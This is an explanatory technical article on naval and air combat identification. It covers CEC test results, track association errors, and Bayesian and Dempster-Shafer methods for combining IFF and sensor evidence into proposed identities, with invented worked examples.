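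A later US test summary, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, reports that the ship version proved effective and suitable in its 2001 operational evaluation. Another edition, from around 2004, adds that mismatches with ships' combat systems and data links still kept operators from getting the system's full benefit.

The most detailed public evidence of faults in CEC comes from 2012 and 2013 tests of the version for the E-2D radar aircraft. DOT&E judged it not operationally effective and inferior to the version on the older E-2C. Errors in aligning one unit's sensors with another's "seriously degraded" the system's ability to keep tracks identical across units. Single objects appeared as multiple tracks far more often than in the past. Mismatches between CEC and the aircraft's own computer also degraded the picture aboard ships and other aircraft in the network, whose crews could not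 see the cause.

The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2015) added $9.8 million to the following year's request, partly to address the duplicate tracks. When the Navy tested the E-2D version again in 2019, DOT&E found signs that it had corrected some of the earlier faults. But the testers did not carry out four planned events, failed to record CEC data aboard the aircraft in two others, and used the wrong IFF mode. DOT&E called the test inadequate and the equipment "not reliable".

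Tests of the current ship versions have mostly been inconclusive, often for reasons unrelated to CEC. In July 2023, a lack of available missiles and an unreliable E-2D prevented several test events with Aegis ships, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)* for that fiscal year. In December 2023, a supporting unit's equipment broke down during a test with a Zumwalt-class destroyer. The following year's edition reports that testers therefore could not evaluate how well CEC distributed data, one of their main objectives. In March 2025, the cruiser USS Chosin ran tracking exercises with the destroyer USS Mustin, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin cut the test short.

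DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) concludes that there is still too little data to judge the versions of the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) on Aegis ships, Zumwalt-class destroyers and Ford-class carriers. The Navy now expects to finish testing them in fiscal 2028. It has used CEC for two decades, and the missing test data do not show that the system works badly. But no independent finding yet supports claims such as "flawless coordination", the phrase Kunstmann (2025) uses in the Navy article *Cooperative Engagement Capability*.

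### Deciding which reports belong together

To associate a new report with a track, software first predicts where each tracked contact should be when the report arrives. The simplest prediction assumes constant speed and course: new position = last position + velocity × elapsed time.

The software then draws an acceptance region around the prediction. If the prediction's typical error is *σ*ₚ and the new report's is *σ*ᵣ, their combined error is √(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ᵣ²), and the region might extend to three times that error. If several reports fall inside, the software can take the nearest, or compare all possible pairings of reports and tracks and choose the set with the smallest total distance.

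Software usually waits for more than one report before displaying a new aircraft, because a single report may be a stray echo. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) gives four matching reports in seven opportunities as a typical rule for surveillance. A ship under missile attack cannot wait that long, so the self-defence software it describes also compares the target's approach speed in each report. This excludes so many chance matches that two reports can be enough.

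Thomas and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that an unrelated report falls inside an acceptance region by chance:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *A*/*G*)ᴺ

Here *A* is the size of the acceptance region, *G* is the size of the area around it and *N* is the number of reports in that area on each radar scan. With 20 reports scattered over 400 square kilometres, a region of 1 square kilometre has a 5 per cent chance of containing a wrong report. Doubling the region's width quadruples its area and raises the chance to 18 per cent. The formula treats reports as randomly scattered, but aircraft bunch together in formations and on air routes, where the risk is higher. Shrinking the region reduces the risk, but if the region is too small, the correct report will fall outside it when the contact turns sharply or the report has a small position error.

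### A friend's identity on an attacker's track

Suppose two aircraft are flying south side by side, 3 kilometres apart. The western one is a friend and the eastern one is an attacker. Ship A's radar tracks both, but neither answers its IFF query. Ship B receives a valid reply from the friend but cannot see the attacker, which is behind a headland. A navigation fault places ship B 2 kilometres east of its true position, so every contact it reports is also 2 kilometres too far east. Ship B sends ship A a finished track labelled "friend".

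The report is 4 seconds old when it arrives. Both aircraft are flying at 250 metres per second, so ship A's software correctly moves the reported position 1 kilometre south before comparing it with its own tracks. That leaves only the east–west difference. If the combined error is normally 0.8 kilometres, an acceptance region three times that size extends 2.4 kilometres.

| Ship A's track | East–west position | Distance from ship B's report, at 2 km | Inside the region? |
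|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0 km | 2 km | Yes |
| Attacker | 3 km | 1 km | Yes |

The software picks the nearer track and labels the attacker a friend. The real friend stays unidentified, so ship A's crew is now more likely to fire at it than at the attacker. The IFF reply was genuine and both radars worked. The match does not look suspicious, because a difference of 1 kilometre is ordinary when the typical error is 0.8. A stricter limit of 1.5 kilometres would make the problem worse by excluding the correct track and keeping the wrong one. A compass error of just over 1 degree would cause the same shift for a contact 100 kilometres from ship B.

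If ship B could see both aircraft, it would report them at 2 and 5 kilometres. Software that matches the reports together, pairing as many as it can, would assign them to the tracks at 0 and 3 kilometres. Each report would then differ from its track by 2 kilometres in the same direction, which suggests a misalignment that gridlock could remove. Software that matches one report at a time, starting with the friend's, would still attach the friend's identity to the attacker. It would then find no free track near the report at 5 kilometres and create a third track for an aircraft that does not exist.

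Ship A's crew has two other ways to discover the error. They can query the supposed friend again and notice that it never answers. If ship B is within radar range, they can also compare ship B's radar echo with the position ship B reports for itself on Link 16. The echo will be 2 kilometres west of that position.

### Faults in the shared picture

*Navy Interoperability*, an article by the US research organisation CNA, describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter are all tracking the same jet. Their displays disagree about its position, course or identity, and one shows two aircraft. None of the crews knows about the disagreement. CNA, whose analysts have studied data-link errors since the 1980s, calls this situation incredibly common but gives no rate. According to the article, such mismatches have frequently caused friendly aircraft to be mistaken for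 hostile ones, and hostile aircraft for friendly ones, over the past three decades.

Duplicate tracks appear when alignment errors or delays push a report outside the acceptance region of the track it belongs to. They can also appear when one track reaches a ship by two routes, for instance directly through CEC and again through Link 16, which can carry CEC's composite tracks to other units. The crew then sees two aircraft instead of one, possibly with different identities. If a friendly aircraft's IFF reply is attached to only one of the tracks, the other looks like an unknown aircraft flying beside it.

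When two aircraft fly close together, their reports can fall into each other's acceptance regions, and the software may merge them into one track with one identity. Engineers can reduce merging by making the acceptance regions smaller, but this will create more duplicate tracks.

A track goes stale when reports stop arriving and the software keeps moving the symbol along the last known course. Suppose an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second turns 90 degrees just after its last report. Thirty seconds later, the symbol is more than 10 kilometres from the aircraft. Unless the display marks the track's age, a stale track looks as reliable as a current one. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) reduces this problem as long as another unit still sees the contact and the network is working, but link failures were among the difficulties aboard the USS Gettysburg.

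Crews refer to contacts by track number, so a changed number can be as dangerous as a wrong position. Suppose two ships discover that they have been tracking the same aircraft under two numbers, 2107 and 3315. Their software keeps 3315 and releases 2107, which another unit later gives to a different aircraft. An officer who remembers the old number and asks for the speed and height of 2107 will get those of the second aircraft. A change of track number played a part in the USS Vincennes case in 1988.

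Units can also agree on a contact's position but show different identities for it. One crew may have received an IFF reply that has not yet reached the others, which is harmless if the next message resolves the difference. Lasting conflicts arise when units apply different identification rules or when an operator has changed a category by hand. Automatically adopting the newest identity would make the displays agree, but one crew's mistake could then replace a correct identity on all of them. Comparing the evidence is safer, though crews may have to do this by voice if the link carries only the category.

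CNA traces many of these faults to combat systems that process the same standard messages in different ways. During exercises, its analysts record what each operator's display shows, compare the displays with one another and with GPS recordings from the aircraft, and then search the message logs for the cause of any mismatch. In the 1990s this work helped produce a common algorithm for matching tracks, which CNA describes as nearly universal in US and allied systems. A decade later, new mismatches appeared because engineers were interpreting the standard differently and more data links were interacting. The method is good at finding faults after an exercise, but it cannot warn a crew during an attack because the contact supplies no GPS recording to compare.

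### Friendly positions and shared maps on the ground

Ground units can join the same networks as ships for contacts in the air. Kunstmann notes that the US Marine Corps has a mobile ground version of CEC that exchanges data with the Navy's. For vehicles and troops on land, commanders rely much more on units' reports of their own positions, which appear as friendly symbols on a shared map.

To save network capacity, a vehicle's terminal can wait to report its position until a set time has passed or the vehicle has moved a set distance, whichever comes first. If the settings are five minutes and 800 metres, a vehicle driving at 10 metres per second reports every 80 seconds, so its symbol can be 800 metres behind it. If the network takes another minute to deliver the report, the gap can grow to 1.4 kilometres, which is too much for an artillery crew checking whether friendly troops are near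 a target. A parked vehicle sends nothing for five minutes at a time, and meanwhile other units cannot tell whether it is parked, jammed or destroyed.

An allied battalion with incompatible software appears on the map only if a gateway translates its reports or someone enters its position by hand, and both take time. Troops on foot may have no terminal. A blank area on the map is therefore poor evidence that no friendly forces are there.

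Ukraine's Delta system shows friendly positions and enemy sightings on a digital map that troops can open on phones, tablets and laptops. The sightings come from drones, observers and other sources, and many are one-time reports rather than continuous tracks, because nobody may still be watching the vehicle. This makes association, or deciding whether two reports describe the same target, harder than it is for aircraft. Suppose two drone crews each mark a tank, three minutes and 400 metres apart. A tank moving at only 3 metres per second could have covered 540 metres in that time, so the marks may show one tank or two. Without a measured speed and course, software has little basis for predicting a tank's position, so somebody may have to compare the images.

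Inside Defense reports that DOT&E labelled the Command Post Computing Environment, the US Army's equivalent for headquarters, operationally ineffective and unsuitable for soldiers. That rating covers the software as a whole and does not measure how accurate its positions are.

A crew may not notice that it has lost its connection to a shared map, because its device may keep displaying the last map it received. Unless the screen shows each symbol's age, the crew may fire at a place the enemy left an hour ago. When the connection returns, delayed reports can arrive together. If the software sorts them by arrival time instead of observation time, an old sighting can replace a newer one.

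## How evidence from several sources is combined into a proposed identity

Within a few seconds, one track can collect a missing IFF reply, a camera classifier's output and a data-link report from another ship. These pieces of evidence differ in strength and may conflict. NATO's Identification Data Combining Process (STANAG 4162) is a standard method for combining them into one recommendation. The August 2026 catalogue of NATO standards from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists a third edition, issued on 17 April 2023. Bodenmüller described the process in 2018, when NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) was the current edition, so today's text may differ in detail from that description.

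The process is Bayesian, starting from the mix of friends, enemies and neutrals that planners expect in the area and revising those expectations as evidence arrives. Some systems apply fixed rules instead, and some engineers prefer Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave part of the belief unassigned to any single identity.

### From a declaration to likelihoods

Each source makes a declaration, such as "no valid reply". Engineers work out in advance how often the source makes each declaration for each kind of object, and store the results in a table called the source probability matrix. The table has a row for each declaration and a column for each kind of object the source can distinguish. When the software receives a declaration, it picks out the matching row, which Bodenmüller calls the likelihood vector.

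The kinds of object in the table are often remote from the question of allegiance. An IFF interrogator can only tell whether a working friendly transponder lies in a given direction. Bodenmüller's table for AIS has three kinds of vessel: one that is sending a particular set of data, one that is sending different data, and one with no working transponder. A second table, the mapping matrix, translates these into classes that all sources have in common:

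*P*(*D* | *B*) = *P*(*D* | *O*₁) *P*(*O*₁ | *B*) + … + *P*(*D* | *O*ₘ) *P*(*O*ₘ | *B*)

Here *D* is the declaration, *O*₁ to *O*ₘ are the kinds of object that the source distinguishes, and *B* is a common class such as "friend".

In an invented example for IFF, the interrogator misses the reply of a working friendly transponder on the bearing 2 per cent of the time, and never gets a valid reply if there is no such transponder. Of friends, 97 per cent have a working transponder. Of enemies and neutrals, 1 per cent fly so close to a friend that its reply seems to come from them. The probability of "no valid reply" is then 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.05, for a friend, and 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 1, or about 0.99, for an enemy or a neutral. The 0.05 is the share of friends that are silent and should not be read as the probability that a silent contact is a friend.

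Bodenmüller usually uses six common classes, dividing own forces, enemy forces and non-aligned parties each into civil and military. The classes must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Engineers can prepare several mapping matrices for one source and switch between them when conditions change, for example when someone is jamming a radar or an operator has marked a vessel as a spoofing target.

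This design does not use the first table for ATR and GMTI radar, because they already supply class probabilities. If a GMTI radar reports a wheeled vehicle at 70 per cent, the software gives "wheeled vehicle" 0.70 and divides the remaining 0.30 equally among the other classes. This is convenient but risky, because a neural network's scores partly reflect how common each class was in its training images, and likelihoods should not depend on that.

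Suppose fishing boats made up 60 per cent of a network's training images, and patrol boats and tugs 20 per cent each. The network scores a boat at 67 per cent fishing boat, 24 per cent patrol boat and 9 per cent tug. Dividing each score by that type's share of the training images and rescaling gives about 40, 43 and 16 per cent, so the image itself is slightly stronger evidence for a patrol boat than for a fishing boat. Without this correction, the software would count the training mix as evidence and then apply the mix of boats that planners expect as well.

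### Bayes' rule and the loss table

Once every source has a likelihood vector over the same classes, the software multiplies the vectors class by class. It then applies Bayes' rule:

*P*(*B*ⱼ | *D*) = *P*(*D* | *B*ⱼ) *P*(*B*ⱼ) / [*P*(*D* | *B*₁) *P*(*B*₁) + … + *P*(*D* | *B*ₙ) *P*(*B*ₙ)]

*D* now represents all the declarations. *P*(*B*ⱼ) is the prior, the share of contacts in the area that planners expect to belong to class *B*ⱼ. NATO calls this the force mix ratio. The result, *P*(*B*ⱼ | *D*), is the posterior, the probability that the contact belongs to class *B*ⱼ given the evidence.

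The software could simply propose the class with the highest posterior. Bodenmüller notes that designers usually add a step, because operators want one of the standard identity categories. In that step, the software takes each category's costs from the loss table and weights them by the posterior:

expected loss of a category = *P*(*B*₁ | *D*) *L*₁ + … + *P*(*B*ₙ | *D*) *L*ₙ

*L*ⱼ is the loss from choosing that category when the contact's true class is *B*ⱼ. The category with the lowest expected loss becomes the proposed identity.

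The design is older than the 2009 edition of the standard. In October 2000, Stroscher and Schneider presented a prototype at a NATO symposium in their paper *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*. They had helped develop the standard, and they built the prototype on a draft of it for a German air-surveillance centre, where they used both simulated and live data.

### A worked example

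All the figures in this example are invented. A ship is tracking an aircraft that has not answered the ship's encrypted IFF query. A patrol aircraft's camera classifier labels the tracked aircraft a "combatant", meaning a fighter or bomber. Planners expect half of the aircraft in the area to be friendly, a tenth to be enemy and the rest neutral.

| | Friend | Enemy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
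| Likelihood of no IFF reply | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood of "combatant" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product of the three | 0.0225 | 0.0891 | 0.0396 |
| Posterior | 15% | 59% | 26% |

The products add up to 0.1512, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities. Silence is strong evidence against "friend", and the classifier's declaration is evidence against "neutral". "Enemy" is the only class that fits both declarations, so its probability rises from 10 to 59 per cent, even though neither source can identify an enemy by itself.

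Suppose the loss table has only two categories, "hostile" and "unknown". Labeling a contact "hostile" has a loss of 100 if it is a friend or neutral and 0 if it is an enemy. Labeling it "unknown" has a loss of 30 if it is an enemy, because the crew loses time, and 5 otherwise.

- Hostile: 0.15 × 100 + 0.59 × 0 + 0.26 × 100 = 41
- Unknown: 0.15 × 5 + 0.59 × 30 + 0.26 × 5 = 20

The software proposes "unknown", although the contact is more likely to be an enemy than anything else. With these losses, "hostile" is the better choice only when the probability that the contact is an enemy exceeds 76 per cent.

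The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Friend | Enemy | Neutral | Loss if "hostile" | Loss if "unknown" | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 59% | 26% | 41 | 20 | Unknown |
| Software counts the classifier's report twice | 19% | 77% | 4% | 23 | 24 | Hostile |
| Known interrogator fault raises a friend's chance of silence to 0.60 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 78 | 11 | Unknown |

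In the last case, the contact behaves as before, but the ship's interrogator is missing most replies. The lack of a reply is therefore weak evidence about the contact, and "friend" becomes the most likely class. Unless someone tells the software about the fault, it will keep using 0.05 and put the chance of a friend at 15 per cent instead of 68.

The last two categories in the table's middle row are so close that a small change in any input could reverse the proposal. When expected losses are too close to separate, Bodenmüller advises making the final choice by fixed rules. Engineers would have to set the margin that counts as too close. Here, a margin of even 2 points would have stopped the double-counted report from producing an automatic "hostile".

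### How priors and losses change the proposal

Doubling the enemy's share of the prior has almost the same effect as counting the classifier twice. If planners raise that share from 10 to 20 per cent and reduce the other two in proportion, the probability of an enemy rises to 76.3 per cent. The expected losses are then 23.7 for "hostile" and 24.1 for "unknown", so the software proposes "hostile". If planners expect only 1 per cent of aircraft to be enemy, the same two declarations give a 12 per cent probability of an enemy, and "neutral" is the most likely class.

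Stroscher and Schneider investigated the effect of imprecise priors and found no problem as long as the sources contributed something to the identification. They published no figures, and the effect depends on how strong the evidence is. If the contact in the example had sent a valid encrypted reply, with likelihoods of 0.95 for a friend and 0.01 for anyone else, the software would calculate a 99 per cent chance that it was a friend under either the original prior or the doubled one. A poor prior does most harm when the evidence is weak or mixed, which is also when a crew is most likely to want a recommendation.

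Priors also go out of date. A force mix ratio from the morning's intelligence may be badly wrong an hour after an attack begins or after civil authorities close the airspace. One figure for a whole area can hide large local differences. For example, airliners may make up most of the contacts on an air route but few of those 50 kilometres from it.

Switching to another loss table can have a similar effect. If the aircraft in the example enters the ship's self-defence zone and the loss assigned to leaving an enemy "unknown" rises from 30 to 80, the expected loss for "unknown" rises from 20 to 49. The expected loss for "hostile" is still 41, so "hostile" becomes the proposal, though the probability of an enemy is still 59 per cent. An operator who sees only the label change could easily think that new evidence about the aircraft had arrived.

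An intermediate category between "unknown" and "hostile", such as "suspect", gives some protection against errors in the inputs, provided that crews treat it as a reason to look further and not as a weaker form of "hostile". Suppose the table gives "suspect" a loss of 10 for an enemy and 25 for anyone else. Its expected loss in the original example is 16, so the software proposes it instead of "unknown". When the software counts the classifier twice, the expected loss is 13 for "suspect" and 23 for "hostile", so the software still proposes "suspect". The enemy probability would have to exceed 88 per cent before it proposed "hostile".

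### Sources that contradict each other

Multiplying likelihoods can hide a serious disagreement between sources. Suppose the ship receives a valid encrypted reply from a contact, but its ESM receiver matches the contact's radar to an enemy fighter. Rescaled so that each set adds up to one, the likelihoods for friend, enemy and neutral are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 from IFF, and 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 from ESM. With the same prior as before, the posterior for "friend" is 96 per cent, even though the two sources can hardly both be right about the same aircraft. The reply may have come from a friend flying beside an enemy.

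In Bodenmüller's account, the software therefore compares every pair of likelihood vectors before it multiplies them. It reports a possible conflict in any of three situations:

- One source makes a class very likely, and the other makes the same class very unlikely.
- The two sources make different classes very likely.
- A measure of the overall distance between the vectors exceeds a threshold, which is mainly useful when there are many classes.

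The IFF and ESM reports above would fail the first two tests under any sensible threshold. In the worked example, by contrast, neither source makes any single class very likely. The missing reply leaves enemy and neutral at 49 per cent each, and the classifier leaves friend and enemy at 47 per cent each. If "very likely" means at least 80 per cent, the software would report no conflict. At 45 per cent it would report several, even though both sources are compatible with an enemy. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each class, but a low one will alert the operator to ordinary differences between sensors, and a high one will miss real contradictions.

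After multiplication, the software compares the combined evidence with the prior. In the worked example, the two declarations without the prior give an 86 per cent probability of an enemy, while planners expected 10 per cent. A large enough gap triggers an alert. The gap could mean that a source is wrong, that the prior is out of date, or that the crew has found one of the few enemies in the area. The tests cannot show which explanation is correct, so an operator has to investigate.

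Stroscher and Schneider write that their prototype's internal checks reliably detected inconsistent indications of allegiance. This is the developers' own assessment, and they published no detection or false-alarm rate. Bodenmüller likewise says that the Airbus systems met military operators' expectations, but publishes no results because they would disclose restricted information. Both accounts describe the process clearly but give very little evidence of how often its proposed identities are correct.

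### One report counted twice

The software may multiply likelihoods only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the contact's true class is known, one source's declaration gives no further information about the other's. Two copies of the same report do not meet this condition.

In the worked example, the patrol aircraft might send the classifier's declaration both directly to the ship and to a second ship, which forwards it to the first. If the first ship's software treats the copies as separate evidence, it multiplies by 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10 again. "Neutral" then drops from 26 to 4 per cent and "enemy" rises to 77, even though both copies come from the same picture. Further copies would push "neutral" toward zero, but "enemy" would never rise above 80 per cent, because the classifier can't tell friendly combatants from enemy ones.

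The pairwise conflict tests do not detect this error because they check for disagreement between reports, and copies of the same report agree. An operator may even mistake the duplicate for confirmation from another ship.

To avoid counting the same observation twice, each report is labelled with the unit, the sensor and the time of the observation. If two copies of a report both carry the label "patrol aircraft, camera 1, 14:02:10", the receiving software detects the match and multiplies by that report's likelihood vector only once. A later picture from the same camera has a different time, so the software can process it separately.

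A bare category such as "suspect" carries no label identifying its source, so a ship can mistake its own judgement for independent support. For example, ship A sends "suspect" to ship B, which treats it as new evidence and becomes more confident. Ship A then receives its own judgement back as apparent confirmation. Stroscher and Schneider's prototype exchanged source data before anyone had interpreted it as friendly or hostile, in order to "keep control on the data sources". Stroscher and Schneider, like Bodenmüller, reduce the amount of data by giving units a common set of predefined likelihood vectors, so that messages can refer to a vector instead of including its numbers.

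### Separate reports with a common cause

Recording the origin does not help when two genuine observations are wrong for the same reason. Suppose two ships query the same silent contact. With the figures used earlier, a friend has a 5 per cent chance of not answering one query. If the queries were independent, the chance of not answering either would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. But 3 per cent of friends have no working transponder, and none of them will answer either ship. The correct figure is

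0.97 × 0.02² + 0.03 = 0.0304

or about 3 per cent, which is 12 times higher. In the worked example, the wrong figure would reduce the probability of a friend from 15 per cent to below 1. The correct one reduces it to about 10. A crew can repeat an IFF query many times without learning much more, because a broken transponder stays broken.

The software in Bodenmüller's account avoids this mistake by combining sources of the same type before it maps them to friend, enemy and neutral. When it combines them, the only question is whether a working friendly transponder is present. The combined likelihood of the two silent queries is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if it is, and 1 × 1 = 1 if it isn't. Mapping these to "friend" then gives the correct 3 per cent. Software that mapped each query first and then multiplied would get 0.25 per cent.

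Image classifiers are harder to correct in this way. Two cameras on different aircraft may use the same neural network, and both may mistake the same business jet for a bomber. The second report leaves the probability of an enemy at 59 per cent if the cameras' errors always coincide, and raises it to 77 per cent if the errors are independent. The true figure is probably in between, and engineers can find it only by testing the cameras on the same objects and counting how often both make the same mistake. The 2009 edition of the standard has a chapter on ways to combine sources that depend on one another.

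### Fixed rules

An identification matrix like those US crews use, or the rules an operator enters in CEC, can produce an identity without using probabilities. A rule might classify an aircraft as "suspect" if it sends no valid IFF reply, is outside every civil air route and is flying toward the force.

The advantages of rules are mostly practical. A commander can read and approve them before an operation, and a crew can explain afterwards why a contact received its label. The same facts always give the same result, and nobody has to estimate how often a friendly unit's transponder fails. Rules can also express orders that have little to do with probability, such as a ban on labelling anything "hostile" inside an air corridor.

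The main weakness of rules is that they treat evidence as either present or absent. An aircraft 9.9 kilometres from the centre of an air route may count as a civil flight and one at 10.1 kilometres as a suspect, although a 200-metre difference is too small to indicate identity. Rules also work poorly when a source gives no answer or several weak indications point the same way. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and the people who wrote the rules are unlikely to have considered them all.

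Fixed rules also rely on a prior, though nobody has written it down. Suppose a rule labels every silent combatant "hostile". Under the assumptions of the worked example, it would be right 59 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent if enemies made up 1 per cent of the traffic. When the traffic changes, planners using a Bayesian system can correct the force mix ratio, whereas those using fixed rules have to notice that the rule has become unsuitable and rewrite it.

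Many of these problems disappear if software calculates the probabilities first and only then applies rules that restrict what it may propose. For example, a rule can require at least one positive sign of an enemy before proposing "hostile". In the worked example, this rule would block "hostile" even after the double counting, because silence and the shape of a combat aircraft are common to friends as well as enemies.

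### Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory divides the total probability among sets of classes, rather than among individual classes as Bayes' rule does. A source can assign part of its belief to "friend or enemy" without specifying how that part splits between them, and leave another part uncommitted by assigning it to the set of all classes.

The two declarations in the worked example fit this format. Suppose the missing reply assigns a belief of 0.95 to "enemy or neutral" and leaves 0.05 uncommitted, while the classifier assigns 0.90 to "friend or enemy" and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. The software combines them by multiplying each amount from one source by each amount from the other and assigning the product to the classes the two sets share.

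| | Classifier: friend or enemy, 0.90 | Classifier: uncommitted, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| **No reply: enemy or neutral, 0.95** | Enemy, 0.855 | Enemy or neutral, 0.095 |
| **No reply: uncommitted, 0.05** | Friend or enemy, 0.045 | Uncommitted, 0.005 |

The theory then gives two figures for each class. Belief counts only the evidence that points to that class alone, and plausibility counts all the evidence that does not rule it out. For "enemy", belief is 86 per cent and plausibility is 100 per cent. The corresponding figures are 0 and 5 per cent for "friend", and 0 and 10 per cent for "neutral". A wide gap between the two figures shows the operator that the evidence has not settled whether the target belongs to that class.

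The best argument for Dempster-Shafer theory is that, before any evidence arrives, it can assign all belief to the whole list of possible identities without dividing it among them. A Bayesian system needs a prior, and an engineer with no information might give friend, enemy and neutral a third each. If a colleague divides "neutral" into airliners and private aircraft and again splits the prior evenly, the probability of an enemy drops from 33 to 25 per cent, only because the list is longer. Bayes' rule can handle an uninformative report just as well, by giving every class the same likelihood, but a posterior of 50 per cent doesn't show whether it is based on an hour of observation or none.

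Leaving out the prior can be dangerous when good information about it exists. An operator needs a single proposal, so the software must assign the uncommitted belief to individual classes. One standard conversion divides it equally among the classes in each set. In the example this makes the probability of an enemy 93 per cent, and with the same loss table the expected loss is 7 for "hostile" and 28 for "unknown". The software would therefore propose "hostile" on evidence that gave 59 per cent under Bayes' rule. The difference arises almost entirely because Bayes' rule included the planners' expectation that only one aircraft in ten would be an enemy. If the software includes the prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 as another source, Dempster-Shafer theory gives 15, 61 and 24 per cent, nearly the same as Bayes' rule.

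Strong conflict between sources causes a different problem, which Farrell (2022) illustrates with a well-known example in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*. One doctor gives migraine a 99 per cent probability and stroke 1 per cent, while another gives allergy 99 per cent and stroke 1 per cent. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so stroke is the only one that both allow. Bayes' rule and ordinary Dempster-Shafer theory both discard the contradictory part and rescale what remains, which raises stroke to 100 per cent.

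Farrell, who works at the laboratory that conceived CEC, prefers the transferable belief model, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory that doesn't rescale the combined beliefs. In the diagnosis example, it leaves 0.01 per cent on the stroke and puts the other 99.99 per cent on the empty set, which means none of the listed diagnoses. He argues that this suits combat identification because the list of possible targets may be incomplete.

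The example is a weaker objection to Bayes' rule than it seems, because the absurd result depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each had given it 1 per cent and their own diagnosis 98, leaving 1 per cent for a stroke, the combined probability of a stroke would be about 0.5 per cent. Engineers can prevent the absurd result by never entering a likelihood of exactly zero. They can also add an "other" class, as Bodenmüller's list of aircraft does, but they would still have to guess how a sensor responds to objects that nobody has described.

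Farrell's reading of the empty set is also too narrow. The doctors' disagreement could mean that the patient has some other illness, but it could equally mean that one doctor is wrong or has the wrong patient's notes. His own article lists evidence assigned to the wrong track among the causes of conflict. When a decision is needed, the model's values are converted to probabilities by dividing by one minus the amount on the empty set, which returns the stroke to 100 per cent in the doctors' case. The model is therefore useful only if the software or the operator checks the size of the conflict before using the final probabilities. Bodenmüller's conflict tests do much the same job in a Bayesian system.

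The model does allow for doubtful association. If the software assigns two pieces of evidence to the same track with high confidence, it keeps only the classes that both allow, as in the table above. If at least one piece belongs to the track but the software cannot determine which, it keeps every class that either allows. When an enemy's track and a civilian's track cross and the software can no longer tell them apart, Farrell similarly gives both tracks the mixed identity "enemy or civilian". If a later picture shows that one is the civilian, the software can safely infer that the other is the enemy only if no third aircraft has joined them in the meantime.

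Dempster-Shafer theory needs more calculation, because the number of possible sets doubles with every added class. Bodenmüller's 12 kinds of air platform can form 4,096 sets. Farrell reduces the work by arranging classes in a tree, from broad categories such as "air" down to specific types, and using only the sets that match its branches. The theory also still requires independent sources. In the example, counting the classifier twice raises the belief in "enemy" from 86 to 94 per cent.

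Allied systems on the same network may use different methods to estimate identity. *Fusion of disparate identity estimates for shared situation awareness* (Oxenham, Challa and Morelande, 2006) presents algorithms that combine identity estimates from several systems, some expressed as probabilities and others as Dempster-Shafer beliefs. It compares the algorithms on a single example from the literature, which is too little to establish how they would perform in operations.

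The Bayesian process seems better for most naval and air-defence work, because forces usually know something about the traffic in their area, and a system that ignores this knowledge will produce too many false "hostile" proposals. Dempster-Shafer theory is more attractive at the start of an operation in an unfamiliar area, when any prior would be a guess. The software should then show the operator both belief and plausibility, because converting them to one number brings back the arbitrary equal split that the theory was meant to avoid.

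## How an operator checks a proposed identity

Software can propose the wrong identity even when its calculations are correct, because a sensor has failed, a report is out of date or evidence was assigned to the wrong track. The operator checks for such faults in the time available, then accepts the identity, changes it or asks for more evidence. The two cases that follow, including all their figures, are invented.

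### A silent aircraft

A warship is tracking the aircraft from the worked example. The aircraft has not answered the ship's encrypted IFF query, a patrol aircraft's camera classifier has labelled it a "combatant", and the software proposes "unknown". When the aircraft enters the ship's self-defence zone, 60 kilometres out, the proposal changes to "hostile". It is closing at 250 metres per second. If the captain is going to fire, he wants to do so before it comes within 20 kilometres, so the operator has 160 seconds to check the proposal.

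The operator first asks why the label changed. The software has switched to the stricter loss table for the self-defence zone, but no new evidence has arrived and the probability of an enemy is still 59 per cent. Under that table, "hostile" has the lower expected loss whenever this probability exceeds 54 per cent, so a small error in one input could reverse the proposal.

Only two declarations support the label, and neither is specific to an enemy, as an enemy radar signal would be. The camera report is also 50 seconds old, and the aircraft has flown 12.5 kilometres since. The operator checks whether another aircraft crossed its path during that time. If one did, the camera report could belong to that aircraft instead.

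A second warship also labels the track "suspect" on Link 16. The link does not carry the reason for the label, so the operator asks the second crew by voice. That crew relied on the same camera report and has not sent its own IFF query. The matching label therefore adds no evidence, but the crew could get some by querying the track with its own interrogator.

To test the ship's own interrogator, the operator can query aircraft whose identity is already certain. Ten friendly aircraft are reporting their positions over Link 16, but only four answer the query, when about 95 per cent of friends should. If the misses were independent, a healthy interrogator would miss six or more out of ten about three times in a million. Friends close to the contact's bearing matter most, since an antenna can fail in only one direction. The operator also checks that the ten position reports are still updating,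 which shows that the link is working. Crews have missed equipment faults of this kind in real operations.

Once the operator enters the fault, the probability of a friend rises to 68 per cent and the probability of an enemy drops to 22 per cent. The proposal returns to "unknown", even under the stricter loss table.

The operator then considers what other evidence there should be if "hostile" is wrong. A friend would probably answer the second warship's query and might be following a return route. An airliner should have a civil transponder code and a flight plan, and its pilot should answer the radio. Missing evidence counts against an explanation only if it would normally be present under that explanation. For example, an aircraft without a Link 16 terminal never reports its position over Link 16, so the lack of a report doesn't indicate whether it is friendly or hostile.

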